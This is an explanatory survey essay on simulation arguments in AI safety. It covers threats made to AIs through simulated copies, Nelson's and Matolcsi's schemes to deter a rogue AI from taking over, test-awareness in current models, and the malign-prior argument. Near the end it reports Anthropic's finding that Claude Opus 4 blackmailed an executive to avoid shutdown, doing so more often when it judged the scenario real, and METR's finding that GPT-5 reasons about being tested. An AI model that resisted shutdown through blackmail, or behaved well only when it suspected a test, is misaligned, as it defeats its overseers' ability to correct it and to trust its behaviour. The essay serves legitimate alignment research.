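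Without simulation, a threat game typically has two stable outcomes. In one, the stranger makes a threat that he is bound to carry out, and the AI gives in. In the other, the stranger makes no threat because the AI would refuse. Each is an *equilibrium*, meaning that neither side gains by changing its own choice alone. Subsidising the stranger to simulate the AI removes the equilibrium in which the AI gives in, so being able to predict the AI's answer can leave him worse off. In another game, this can happen even when simulation is free and the stranger can choose not to use it.

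Without the subsidy, however, every equilibrium of the original game in which nobody randomises survives, even if simulation is free. A stranger who is sure the AI will give in learns nothing by simulating it, so he doesn't bother. An AI that knows this has only hostage copies to consider, not predictive ones, and it gives in. Easy prediction therefore protects an AI that people expect to refuse or are unsure about, but it may do nothing for one with a reputation for giving in.

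Simulation can also help both sides, as it does in the paper's main example. Alice considers letting a company's AI manage her $100,000. If the AI is honest, they split a profit of $50,000, but the company could have told it to steal everything. Without simulation, Alice walks away. If she can pay $7,000 to test the AI, there is an equilibrium where she tests it five times in six and the company cheats 7% of the time. On average, this leaves Alice $16,250 better off and the company $25,000 better off. More generally, if distrust of the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, cheap enough simulation makes possible an equilibrium that both players prefer. Simulation can hurt both when the simulated player needs to keep a secret. For example, people won't start a business with a partner who can learn their passwords by simulating them.

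For threats, the model's most important assumption is that the simulator always makes his best reply to what he has learned. The model therefore doesn't cover someone who has committed to threatening everyone, including those he knows will refuse. It also assumes that the simulation is perfectly accurate, predicts even the target's own coin tosses, and runs the same program that the simulator will later deal with. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) covers agents whose coin tosses the simulator can't predict.

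### Simulations inside simulations

In Kovarik and colleagues' later paper, a device lets both players together watch a simulation of themselves in the same situation before they act. The simulated players first watch a simulation of their own, and so on, but at each level there is a small chance, say 1%, that the device shows nothing and the players must act at once. Only the real players' actions have consequences.

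Their main theorem is that this is equivalent to playing the game repeatedly, with a 99% chance of another round each time. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round and reality to the last. So two self-interested players can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Each cooperates as long as the other has cooperated in every deeper simulation, and defects otherwise. Defecting benefits a player only in reality, and however many simulations a player has just watched, they should assign only a 1% probability to this being reality. Kovarik and colleagues show that most of the usual rules for self-locating belief give that figure, so the result doesn't depend on the dispute over self-indication.

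Simulation can have the same effect as a reputation, because the players running the simulation watch what the simulated agent does and will base their own actions on it.

But nested simulations, like repeated games, also support unfair outcomes. For example, one player can insist that the other accept being cheated whenever the number of simulations below is divisible by ten, and punish any refusal. Kovarik and colleagues expect this to matter little in practice, because people would have to hand over their decisions to a program that the device can run, which they would do only if they expected to gain. That reasoning doesn't apply to a threatener who has stolen the AI's program and can run it without the AI's consent.

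Cooperation requires both the nesting and the uncertainty about depth. If the simulated players have no simulation to watch, the real players know they are real as soon as they see a simulation, and they defect. If the number of levels has a known limit, the game is like a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, and cooperation unravels from the end.

### Prediction without a copy

All of this assumes that a simulated instance can't tell that it is simulated. An AI might object that it is conscious and that no simulation could be. Kovarik and colleagues reply that an AI receives the world as a stream of bits, which a simulator can in principle reproduce exactly, and that running the same program on the same computer with simulated inputs makes no obvious difference to what it is. Even if the objection were right, it wouldn't help the AI much, because a copy without consciousness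 would go through the same steps and wrongly conclude that it was conscious and therefore the original, and its answer would still decide what the stranger did.

An agent is harder to simulate convincingly when it acts through outside systems. A program that reads a list of numbers and returns the size of a donation can't distinguish a test from a real decision. If it has to make the donation through its owner's online bank account, the simulator must imitate the bank as well. An AI that manages a reserve of money has this kind of access, so simulating it convincingly would take a lot of resources.

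However, the stranger may not need a copy of the AI to predict its answer. He could read its source code and find a rule that rejects every demand backed by a threat, or he could reason that owners this cautious wouldn't have built an AI that gives in. Neither method creates a second instance with the AI's memories that reads the message, so Elga's indifference principle gives the AI no reason to think that it is the prediction.

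Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent might still identify with the prediction. Perhaps behaviour is what matters, so that anything certain to match the agent's choice counts as a copy of the agent. They also work out a version of their theory that needs no simulations. In this version, the more strongly the behaviour of some part of the world responds to small changes in the agent's policy, the more weight the agent gives to being that part. The same policies are ratifiable as in the version with simulations.

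But many different sets of weights do this equally well. In a second version of the twins' problem, one permissible calculation gives Dorothea a credence of 1/3 in being herself and another gives her 1/6, and both imply that she should cooperate. These numbers seem more like a device for getting a causal decision theorist to the right policy than her opinion about who she is, and an AI that is sure it isn't a line in someone's proof has little reason to adopt them.

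Other philosophers also conclude that the agent should refuse, but they argue that it chooses what its program outputs wherever anyone runs the program or reasons about it. Cooper and colleagues point out that in the simulation argument, the agent affects either its own act or the prediction, depending on which instance it is, whereas on this view it affects both at once. The view applies both to predictors that read the agent's code and to those that simulate it, but it requires a kind of influence over past predictions that most causal decision theorists reject.

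An AI that accepts neither idea, and knows that the stranger only reads code, has only the original and the hostages to consider. Refusing can't be evidence that the demand won't arrive, because it already has. With six hostages, both causal and evidential decision theory therefore recommend giving in, unless the AI bound itself beforehand. An updateless AI still refuses, because agents with a policy of refusing don't get the demand. The stranger therefore has a reason to read the AI's code instead of running it. But he also has to convince the AI that he only read it, because with six hostages, a probability of just over 0.2 that he ran a predictive copy is enough to make refusing the better choice.

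## Deterring a powerful AI with the thought that it may be simulated

In 2007 Rolf Nelson proposed using simulations to deter a rogue AI from wiping out humanity. A rogue AI is one that has escaped human control and doesn't share human interests. Nelson's plan is meant to work even if nobody in its world can stop the AI, because the simulators live in a different possible future, in which AI turned out well.

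### Nelson's promise

Nelson posted the plan to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. He imagined two ways the year 2040 could go. In one, people build a *friendly AI*, which shares their interests and keeps them safe. In the other, they accidentally release a rogue AI whose only goal is to carry out some calculation to 400 decimal places. It is about to turn the whole Earth into computer hardware for the job, which would kill everyone. Nelson supposed that nothing anyone did in 2007 could make the good future more likely, but that he could still make a public promise:

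1. If the friendly AI arrives, he will ask it, in about 2050, to make a copy of the rogue AI that might have arisen instead, with the same goals, beliefs and observations.
2. He will run the copy until it thinks it is about to decide whether to destroy mankind.
3. If the copy goes ahead, he will switch it off, and it will never finish its calculation.
4. If it holds back and rewrites itself to be friendly, he will let it finish the calculation by harmless means.

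A real rogue AI in 2040 will have read this promise on the internet. It can't tell whether it is the original in 2040 or a simulated copy in 2050, so it may hold back. Nelson claimed only a small chance of success. Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, points out that the rogue AI may doubt that anyone will build a friendly AI, that Nelson will have access to one in 2050, or that a friendly AI could model it.

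How much doubt the AI needs to be deterred depends on how much it gains by taking over. Suppose it would complete its calculation with probability 0.999 if it took over the Earth and 0.99 if it left people alone. If its credence that it is a copy is s, taking over succeeds with probability 0.999(1 − s), since a copy that tries it is certain to fail. Holding back is better if s is above about 0.9%. If the AI had only a 50% chance of completing the calculation when it left people alone, s would have to be above about 50%.

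### Why a sample of possible AIs is enough

In Nelson's plan, the friendly AI can simulate a random sample of rogue AIs, as long as each kind appears in the sample about as often as it would really arise. It doesn't have to simulate every possible rogue AI, which nobody could do because a rogue AI might want any of countless things.

Let f be the chance that a friendly AI arises, and m the number of simulations it then runs. For a particular kind of rogue AI, let p be the chance that a real rogue AI is of that kind, and q the chance that a simulated one is. An AI of that kind that accepts self-indication should put its odds of being a copy at

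fmq / ((1 − f)p).

If the simulators draw the kinds of rogue AI in the same proportions as they occur in reality, q equals p and both cancel, so a kind's rarity doesn't affect the odds. With f at 0.1 and 1,000 simulations, the odds are 100 to 0.9, or about 111 to 1, whether there are ten kinds of rogue AI or a trillion.

We can't get these odds from Elga's indifference principle, because it covers only instances in the same world. Here the original exists in one possible future and the copies in another, so the AI is partly uncertain about what the world contains. An AI that uses self-sampling, with all rogue AIs on the verge of a takeover as its reference class, would have a 10% credence that it is a copy, however many simulations the friendly AI ran. That is still far above the 0.9% in the first example.

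Nelson also saw that he didn't need to know which promise would work best. In November 2007 he posted an "Open Promise" on the blog where he later published *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012). Its signatories would ask a friendly AI, once they had one, to pick the best promise they could have made, and would then keep it. The rogue AI would have to work out for itself what that promise would have been. The signatories would be bound only if keeping the promise took no more than about 0.00001 of their resources, required nothing blatantly unethical, and improved humanity's prospects by a similar fraction. Cutting the chance of humanity's destruction from 50% to below 49.9995% would meet the last condition.

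Others later recast the plan as cooperation. The friendly AI uses a small share of its resources on what the rogue AI wants in futures where the friendly AI wins, and in return the rogue AI spares humanity in futures where it wins. Each simulates the other to check that it would keep its side of the deal. People call this *acausal trade*, an exchange between parties who can't communicate but act on predictions of each other. On this view, neither side moves first and the rogue AI has something to gain, but humans in the good futures have to give up some resources.

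### Which goals are exposed

The plan can influence an AI only if the simulators control something the AI wants. The standard example of an AI the plan might not influence is the paperclip maximiser, which wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible.

| What the AI wants | What simulators can offer it | Can they deter it? |
|---|---|---|
| A finite calculation, completed anywhere | Time to finish it | Yes, cheaply |
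| Its own survival, or a steady reward signal | A computer to run on | Yes, cheaply |
| Paperclips that exist outside any simulation | Simulated paperclips | No |
| Paperclips that exist outside any simulation | Real matter to make them from | Yes, if they pay more than holding back costs |
| Something the simulators find abhorrent | A substitute | Only if it accepts one |

A calculation is just as complete when it is done in a simulation, but an AI that wants paperclips may not count simulated ones. Nelson's original promise rewards the copy only with what it can do inside the simulation, so such an AI can reason that it is either real and free to take over, or a copy that can't make any paperclips that matter. It loses nothing by attacking in either case. To influence it, the simulators have to reward it in their own world.

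### Nelson's list of what makes an AI immune

In December 2007 Nelson listed six things that could make an AI "deterrence-proof":

1. It destroys the world before it gets round to considering that it might be in a simulation.
2. Its way of reasoning departs from ideal probability theory and leads it to reject the idea.
3. Its makers, who think their own world is real, build in an axiom that the AI's world is real too.
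4. It evolved, and acting as though the world is real was useful enough to become an axiom.
5. It uses something like evidential decision theory, and decides to create many simulated copies of itself.
6. Its goals refer only to things outside any simulation, or it has an overriding goal of never letting anyone manipulate it.

Nelson called an AI irrational if it never considers that it may be simulated, or rules this out by axiom, because AIs in its position would on average get more of what they want by taking the possibility seriously. But this doesn't make such an AI unlikely, since engineers could easily add an axiom that the world is real and could have ordinary reasons to do so.

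The fifth entry is another form of Dr. Evil's brain race. An AI that expects to win could plan to simulate its earlier self afterwards and let every copy succeed. An evidential agent would then take its decision to attack as evidence that it is probably one of these copies. If rogue AIs win nine times as often as friendly ones, and each winner devotes the same resources to simulations, rogue AIs can run nine times as many on average.

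The longer list in *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* adds failures on the human side. People who survive may not bother to run the simulations, or may keep their promise in some trivial way. Running a rogue AI may cost too much or risk its escape, and later ethical rules may forbid creating intelligent beings for this purpose. On the AI's side, other simulation arguments may outweigh this one, or the AI may have a policy of ignoring coercion or retaliating against it. The AI may also be unable to conceive that it is being simulated. AIXItl, a mathematical model of an agent with limited computing power, has difficulty conceiving of a world with computers as powerful as itself, which a simulator's world would contain.

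Nelson also noticed that people never change their behavior because of simulation arguments, and he suspected that the reasons might apply to other intelligences too. When he came across Elga's paper, he guessed that Elga would honestly answer "No" if asked whether he would really surrender in Dr. Evil's place. If Nelson was right, a capable reasoner can accept every step of the argument and still not act on it.

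### Anthropic capture

Bostrom took up the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014) under the name *anthropic capture*. If an AI thinks that it is quite likely to be in a simulation, and that most of the simulators who could have made it would reward it for cooperating with its makers, it may cooperate even if it could take over the world and would get more of what it wants that way if the world is real. Nobody needs to have promised the AI anything, since it acts on its own estimate of what simulators want. Bostrom had in mind AIs whose goals could be satisfied with modest resources. Such an AI gains little from owning the whole universe, so even a small chance of punishment can outweigh the gain.

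### One planet for ten

Nelson's and Bostrom's versions leave the AI's reward vague, but Matolcsi (2024) specifies one in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. He proposes that if humanity builds a friendly superintelligence and settles much of the universe, it should run many simulations of societies about to build powerful AI. If an AI takes over in one of them but leaves the humans alive and free on Earth, and binds itself never to harm them, the simulators give it ten planets in the real universe. If it harms them, the most it can expect is a server to run on.

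A paperclip maximiser that spares humanity gives up one planet if it is the original and gains ten if it is a copy. In the give-in rule, c is 1 and d is 10, so it should spare humanity when its odds of being a copy are above 1 to 10 (a credence of about 9%). At even odds, sparing humanity gains it 4.5 planets on average. Giving in to the stranger's threat made sense only at odds above 5 to 1.

Matolcsi would also give two planets to an AI that left only some of the population alive and free, and an extra ten to an AI that also improved the Earth in ways its inhabitants didn't mind. He would offer stricter terms to an AI that only wants to survive or finish a bounded task. It is certain to get what it wants if it hands power to a successor that serves humanity and protects it. It has a 50% chance if it merely spares people, and at most a 25% chance if it needlessly harms them.

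The AI must make a binding commitment while it still knows too little to tell whether it is in a simulation, and trying to find out first counts as refusing. It can then conquer the rest of the universe. As it expands, a simulation of its world would have to grow too, so it becomes more confident that it is the original, but by then it can't go back on its commitment.

An AI that leaves people alive may lose more than a planet, because it may have to expand into space more slowly. Matolcsi cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts three more galaxies out of reach forever, about one part in five billion of the reachable universe. Allowing for rival alien civilisations, Matolcsi puts the loss at no more than one part in a hundred million, and thinks enough people would give up one part in ten million to compensate for it.

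He doesn't claim the plan would prevent a bloody takeover. An AI racing against rivals might use weapons of mass destruction if that improved its chance of winning, since the planets it would forfeit are trivial compared with a universe.

### Soares's objections

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had already argued that simulation schemes won't make a superintelligence generous. Some of his objections concern schemes that ask for too much. Suppose people demand half of the reachable universe and promise to use part of it to run copies of the AI and reward those copies with 1% of the total. The AI would end up with only 51% if it handed over half, so it keeps everything. Matolcsi agrees that such schemes fail, so he asks for one planet, offers more than one in return, and takes the reward from futures where humanity won without the AI's help.

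Soares also asks why simulators would reward kindness to humans in particular. They might also reward an AI for pursuing its own goals well, or for making corkscrews. Turchin answers a similar complaint about Pascal's wager, the argument that one should worship God because the possible reward is so large. Critics of the wager usually reply that an agent can ignore tiny probabilities, and that for every god who rewards worship there might be one who punishes it. Turchin responds that an AI's chance of being in a simulation may be well above one half, and that an AI that spares people can change its mind later, whereas killing everyone is irreversible.

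The first of these responses doesn't go far enough, because even an AI that is probably in a simulation may be unlikely to be in one that rewards mercy. Suppose some simulators give the AI ten planets for sparing humanity and others give it ten for destroying humanity. A paperclip maximiser should spare humanity only if its credence in the first kind of simulator exceeds its credence in the second by more than a tenth of its credence that it is the original. Matolcsi thinks this condition will be met, since humanity's descendants have a better reason than anyone else to simulate the Earth at this moment. That seems plausible, though simulators with quite different aims are also possible.

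Another objection is that humanity's chance of success may be tiny. Soares's figures use the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the world keeps splitting into branches and every outcome happens in some branch. If victory depended on 75 even-odds quantum coincidences, only one branch in about 4 × 10²² would win, and the winners could hardly provide a single star for everyone else even if they gave up all their matter. Matolcsi doesn't believe the odds are that low. He also thinks the relevant figure is the chance that a civilisation roughly like ours succeeds, measured from perhaps 200 years ago, because such a civilisation would think of the same plan.

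### Finding the right civilisation to pay for

Soares's most serious objection is that the survivors have to guess which AIs killed the others. One might have wanted paperclips and another giant gold obelisks, and far more civilisations look plausible than physics ever produces. The problem is like guessing the particle positions in a gas that started in one corner of a chamber and has since spread out. Anyone can write down positions that look right, but hardly any of those arrangements, traced backwards in time, would return to the corner. Similarly, survivors who invent plausible civilisations will mostly reward AIs that never existed anywhere.

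In the formula for the odds, this makes q much smaller than p for any AI that really arises. If a million kinds of AI could arise and the simulators spread their runs evenly over ten billion kinds, the odds fall from 111 to 1 to about 0.011 to 1, well below the 0.1 to 1 that a ten-planet offer requires. Each further bit of error halves the odds again, so even modest ignorance could leave the simulators unable to run enough simulations.

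Matolcsi replies that the simulators don't need to copy any real AI exactly, as long as no AI can tell whether it is real or simulated. Suppose that evolved species succeed with AI half the time, and that each success leads to two simulations of a failure. An AI that knows only this should put its chance of being in a simulation at two thirds. It then learns the strength of gravity on its planet and the names of its engineers. These exact details are unlikely in either a real or a simulated world, so if the AI can't tell which is more likely to contain them, it should stay at two thirds.

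Both arguments are valid, but they make different assumptions about what the AI knows. If the AI can recognise that physics would produce its own history but not most of the histories the simulators invent, it should use the true p and q and conclude that it is real. If it knows no more than the simulators, its best estimate of p is q, and the two cancel. A young AI has much less computing power than a civilisation that spans galaxies, which favours Matolcsi's argument.

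Soares's side has an answer that needs no computing power. An AI that gives more credence to simpler explanations may prefer the theory that it sits in an ordinary branch of physics. The simulation theory must also specify a civilisation in some branch and one simulation among all those it might run. Matolcsi's side points out that the theory of a real AI also has to specify which planet it is on. If necessary, the simulators could let life evolve on actual planets and watch it build AI, so that both histories come from physics. This would remove many of the artificial histories, but it would take a lot of resources, and the planets might still produce the wrong mixture of civilisations.

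### Whether anyone would pay, and whether it is a threat

Soares doubts that the survivors would want to give planets away to rescue people elsewhere. He guesses that one large universe is more than twice as good as two small ones, so the trade would lose more value than it gained. Matolcsi answers that not all the survivors would need to contribute, and that some people care more about saving their friends and their friends' children than about using every planet well.

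Commenters on his post questioned whether anyone can bind their future self to such a plan. One compared it to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books and action figures if he ever gets rich, which the adult would ignore. Matolcsi thought the adult would usually honour a vow to spend one part in a hundred million. Another commenter argued that an AI unsure whether people will keep their word can assume a one-half chance that they will and still find the deal worth taking. This holds if the AI was otherwise confident that it was a copy, since halving the expected number of copies lowers the odds from 111 to about 56.

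Some agents refuse threats on principle, so it matters whether this plan is a threat. Matolcsi says it isn't, because even a copy that refuses gets a safe retirement on a server, and he wants every AI he creates to end up glad that it exists. If the default is that nobody makes the copy, refusing leaves it no worse off, so the plan does not meet Armstrong's fourth condition for extortion. Nelson's version is harder to classify, since he would switch the copy off as a punishment, though that too only returns it to not existing. The answer is different for an AI that cares about how its instances fare on average, because badly treated copies lower that average and it would prefer that nobody had made the offer. An AI that expects others to exploit any willingness to give in may ignore the offer, and it might commit to ignoring it before reading about the plan.

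Matolcsi's ethical rules protect the copies but can also reveal to an AI that it isn't one. He would refuse to simulate an AI that was permanently miserable, so such an AI could infer that it was real and had nothing to gain by sparing anyone. Any AI that the simulators are known to be unwilling to simulate could make the same inference.

### Telling reality from a test

All these plans assume that the AI can't tell a simulation from reality. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, a page on the website of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares, considers developers who train an AI in a series of larger and larger simulations, hoping that it will never be sure it has reached the real world. According to the page, the AI would know, because reality is the first place large enough to explain where the AI came from and contains vastly more computing power than the AI needs to run.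 The AI could also make a brilliant stock trade and watch a billion human-level trades follow within a day, a response that its makers couldn't fake.

This argument is convincing for simulations that today's companies could build, but Matolcsi's simulators are a civilisation with the resources of whole galaxies, and they can interfere with the AI's senses and even its thoughts. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations*, a later reply to Soares, imagines simulators who can even delete evidence of the outside world from mathematics and logic. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?* concedes that a superintelligence might worry a little about simulators beyond the real universe, but denies that it would have any reason to think they cared how it treated people. For simulators this powerful, then, the dispute is again about what they want.

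Imperfect simulations weaken the deterrent but may not eliminate it. If 990 of 1,000 simulations contain a flaw that the AI would notice, an AI that notices none can rule out all but ten of them, and its odds of being a copy fall from 111:1 to about 1.1:1. Those odds are still high enough for a ten-planet offer to work. But if reality contains something that no simulation can reproduce, the odds fall to zero once the AI sees it.

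### What current models do when they suspect a test

Today's language models sometimes notice tests. *What if we make it think it’s in a simulation?* quotes the evaluation organisation METR, which found that OpenAI's GPT-5 "sometimes reasons about the fact that it is being tested" and changes its approach to suit the kind of test. The finding does not include a rate for how often this happens.

In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Claude Opus 4, a model several generations older than today's, handled email for a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one version, the researchers told the model to consider whether it was in a test or in real use before it acted. It blackmailed him in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in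 which it said it was a test.

The gap is large, but the researchers sorted the runs by what the model said instead of assigning beliefs at random. Another difference between runs may have affected both the model's verdict and its behaviour.

This also doesn't show that Nelson's deterrent works. A model that suspects a test may behave well because training rewarded good behaviour in situations that looked like tests, or because it takes the scenario for an exercise with an expected answer. It needn't believe that anyone will switch it off, or care if they do. For the deterrent to work, the AI must want something the simulator controls and expect to lose it by misbehaving. It must also act on the suspicion that it is simulated even when everything looks real, which is the case Nelson cares about. In the Anthropic study, the model blackmailed most often when the scenario seemed real to it,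 so any doubt it still had wasn't enough to restrain it.

### Simulation Theology

*A testable framework for AI alignment* (Habdank, 2026) proposes to make up for this by training an AI to have the fear, an approach it calls Simulation Theology. Developers would teach the AI that the universe is a simulation, run by an all-knowing optimiser to train human minds for work outside it. If the AI harmed, enslaved or pacified people, it would spoil the training data, and the optimiser might then intervene or shut everything down, including the AI. Deceiving the optimiser would be pointless because it sees everything.

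The worldview has ten elements, including human free will, parallel universes, miracles that override physics, and the AI's inability to learn the optimiser's exact goal. Habdank justifies each by what it does for safety. Humans are the purpose of the simulation, for example, because otherwise an AI could get rid of them without risking a shutdown. These justifications explain why people would want the AI to believe the worldview, but they give it no reason to think the worldview is true. Even if each element were 80% likely and independent of the others, the probability that all ten are true would be about 11%. The AI also has to be sure that the optimiser values human flourishing while accepting that it can't know the optimiser's exact goal.

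The evidence is thin. Habdank reports no experiments and offers the idea as a hypothesis to test. The main support is an analogy with people with psychopathic traits, who are said to offend far less if they believe that God sees and punishes everything. The work cited for that claim is a 2007 study in which reminders of God made people more generous in an anonymous economic game. It doesn't show that lasting belief restrains psychopaths, let alone language models.

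Habdank proposes fine-tuning existing models on the worldview, examining their internals for signs of the belief, and eventually including the worldview in their initial training. At each stage he would measure how often the models deceive people or resist shutdown. He admits that a model might only pretend to believe. A model could also learn to mention the optimiser whenever it reasons about safety, without becoming any more honest. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar mistake by a game-playing agent. The agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned simply to run to the right.

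Their method of giving models contrasting beliefs to find out whether they are seeking reward suggests a better test. Researchers could teach one version of a model that the optimiser punishes harm to humans, and another that the optimiser exists but doesn't care what happens to humans. If the two versions behave alike in situations that both believe are real, fear of the optimiser isn't restraining them.

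## Manipulation by simulators the agent never meets

A simulator in another universe can't send an AI anything, but it may still manipulate the AI if the AI works out for itself that it is probably one of the simulator's copies. By contrast, Dr. Evil learns of the threat from a letter, and Nelson's rogue AI can find Nelson's promise on the internet.

A distant superintelligence can manipulate somebody else's AI by running many copies of it. The AI then concludes that the superintelligence's computer is the most likely cause of its sensory data, and its beliefs about its surroundings shift to match whatever the superintelligence has arranged for the copies. Yudkowsky calls this "probable environment hacking" in *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in mathematics and AI alignment.

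Suppose the AI with the money reserve aims to do what its programmers really want. It needs some way to identify them, perhaps as whoever causes the keystrokes it receives. In the real world, those are the people at the keyboard, but in the simulation the programmer by this definition is the superintelligence, which generates both the keystrokes and the people who seem to type them. An AI that thinks it is probably in the simulation may therefore conclude that it works for the superintelligence, and try to figure out what the superintelligence wants done with the reserve.

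A policy of refusing threats wouldn't protect this AI, because nobody has threatened it. It has become loyal to the wrong party. It isn't trying to avoid a loss of 200, and it would behave the same way if it cared nothing for its own safety.

### When the attack would work

Yudkowsky expects the attack to succeed by default if three conditions hold:

1. The AI reasons about the causes of its sensory data, and counts itself as part of the world it is reasoning about.
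2. It thinks distant superintelligences probably use a *logical decision theory* and care what happens in its part of the universe.
3. Its goals depend on its beliefs about its surroundings, so that changing the beliefs redirects the goals.

An agent with a logical decision theory chooses as if it were determining the output of its reasoning everywhere, including inside other agents' predictions of it. When such a superintelligence decides to make the copies, it treats that choice as also determining what the distant AI will predict about it. It might then gain control of everything the AI later controls, using only the little compute needed to run some simulations. A superintelligence that used causal decision theory wouldn't make the copies, because they have no effect on an AI it can't reach.

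The superintelligence's actual conduct never affects the AI directly. The AI changes its behavior because of its own prediction of that conduct, so Yudkowsky attributes the immediate harm to the AI's model of the superintelligence. An AI that wrongly predicted a million copies of itself would be misled just as much as one that predicted them correctly.

Yudkowsky notes that the superintelligence would prefer to have the AI expect copies without actually running any. But an AI with a good enough model would realize that the copies wouldn't be run, so the superintelligence would have to run them.

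The two sides' beliefs support each other. If the superintelligence expects the AI to act on this reasoning, it has a reason to make the copies, and the AI is right to believe in them. Otherwise, making the copies would be a waste, and the AI is right to think there are none. Yudkowsky's conditions allow the first outcome but don't seem to rule out the second.

### Whether the AI would be making a mistake

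Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had pointed out the security problem earlier, discussed it with Yudkowsky in comments on the Arbital entry and distinguished two cases. In the weak case, the AI makes a few errors because of its beliefs about simulations, and people correct them. The damage is limited as long as a few errors can't do much harm, but that condition is hard to meet because every prediction system might make its error at the same moment.

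In the strong case, the AI is 99.999% sure that it is in a simulation and could make tens of thousands of errors. Christiano would call this a failure of learning. After wrongly predicting a hundred times that it was in a simulation, the AI should have learned the general rule that it isn't in one. He thinks it fails because it gives equal credence to being each observer, as Elga's indifference principle prescribes.

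Yudkowsky doubted that this was an error. A superintelligence needs very little of its computing power to run an early AI, so if manipulating an AI requires actually running a million copies of it, he expects the superintelligence to run them. A safeguard that removes only false beliefs would then leave this belief in place.

Christiano's rule also doesn't account for simulators who are waiting for a more important decision. A hundred uneventful predictions are evidence only against simulators who would have interfered by now.

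### Simulators hidden in a general prior

In a 2016 blog post, Christiano had described a similar problem in the theory of prediction. *Solomonoff induction*, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, is an idealized method of predicting a sequence of bits. It gives every possible computer program of k bits the weight 2⁻ᵏ, discards programs whose output contradicts the data so far, and takes a weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so shorter programs count for more. The initial weights are called the *Solomonoff prior* or universal prior.

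The method's total loss exceeds that of any predictor in its weighted mixture by at most an amount that depends only on that predictor's weight. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg 2026) derives this bound by measuring loss as the negative logarithm of the probability a predictor gave to what happened. The mixture gives the data at least w times the probability that a member with weight w gives them, so its total loss is at most −log w higher than that member's. For a member with weight 2⁻ᵏ, the difference is at most k bits, however long the sequence.

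A predictor this general can't be computable. For any computable predictor, one can write a program that calculates the predictor's next prediction and then outputs a bit to which it assigned a probability of at most 1/2. The predictor never learns to predict the resulting sequence, even though a program generates it.

Mark Xu sets out Christiano's argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). Suppose we use the Solomonoff prior to predict what a camera will record.

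1. The program we have in mind simulates our universe and then reads off the camera's data. The laws of physics may be short to write down, but picking out one camera in the whole universe takes many bits.
2. Other short programs simulate universes that produce intelligent life. Xu guesses that 16 bytes might be enough, using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules.
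3. Every such program also has a rule for which part of its universe to read as output. Beings who live there could work out which places a short rule would pick, and take control of them.
4. They could use those places to output accurate predictions of our camera, and so keep their program's weight, until we rely on the prior for a decision they care about. Then they would output whatever led us to do what they wanted.

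Xu illustrates the third step with a program that simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints a 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there isn't. We could choose what it prints by moving iron. This program is too long to have much weight, so beings who wanted influence would look for places that a shorter program could read.

Xu argues that a program that is honest at first and deceptive later need not be longer than an honest one, because it contains only the laws of a universe and a rule for reading that universe. The inhabitants come up with the deception themselves.

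The inhabitants also save bits by aiming only at decisions worth influencing. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that favours them, and that one decision in a thousand matters. Ignoring the other universes and decisions gives them an advantage of a factor of 10⁹ to 10¹², or about 30 to 40 bits, over a program that has to pick out our camera without narrowing the options this way.

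In this argument, the simulators gain their weight by being easy to describe, whereas Elga's duplicates gain theirs by number. Wei Dai combines the two in a reply that Cole Wyeth quotes in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). He imagines two universes with the same physics. In one, a civilisation lives on its home planet. In the other, a civilisation has colonised everything and runs a trillion physical reconstructions of that planet, with hidden machines that can interfere. A program that predicts what an observer on any of these planets sees has a length of roughly

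K(physics) + K(starting conditions) + K(location of the planet),

where K is the number of bits needed to describe each item. If all these planets are about equally easy to locate, each reconstruction has about the same weight as the real one, and together they outweigh it by a trillion to one. Dai adds that this requires civilisations to take up such simulations fairly often.

### Objections to the argument

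John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected in a review of Xu's essay that the guarantee prevents the simulators from manipulating the predictions. Their program loses weight whenever they mispredict, so enough training data should remove their influence before anyone relies on the predictions. He noted that the guarantee fails if the world contains a Solomonoff predictor or responds to its predictions, and that real predictions do affect the world. He therefore saw the problem as part of the more general one of how an agent should reason about a world that contains it.

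Christiano replied that the simulators can predict honestly until an important decision depends on an answer that nobody can check in time. The guarantee doesn't rule this out, and the simulators might need only one bad prediction. A prediction that gives the truth a probability of 0.1% loses about 10 bits, so if the best honest program is 1,000 bits long, the guarantee permits about a hundred such mistakes.

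Dai thinks the simulators can also avoid losing weight over time. After interfering in one simulation, they can stop it and use the computer to start another from an untouched copy of the planet's history. Wyeth answers that the moments worth interfering in must be easy to describe, and that they eventually become rare because there are only so many short descriptions. The predictor should then learn that it isn't in this kind of simulation. He concedes that this could take many years, during which the suspicion might still affect important decisions.

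The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist raises a different problem in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024). The simulators can influence the Solomonoff prior, but they live inside computer programs, so they can't compute it or simulate anyone who really uses it. This means they can't work out what to do with their influence. At best they can simulate people who use some practical substitute. But they can't influence the substitute, because a practical method has to return answers quickly and would give little weight to a program that simulates a universe for billions of years before it predicts anything.

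A commenter replied that one can influence a process without reproducing it. One of ten experts advising a government can guess how it decides whom to trust, and use that to get his way, without building a second government. This seems right in general, but it leaves open whether beings in a simple universe could know enough about our decisions. In reply, nostalgebraist compared the idealized argument to a model of air that gets the forces on a wing wrong because it leaves out the thin layer of air next to the wing.

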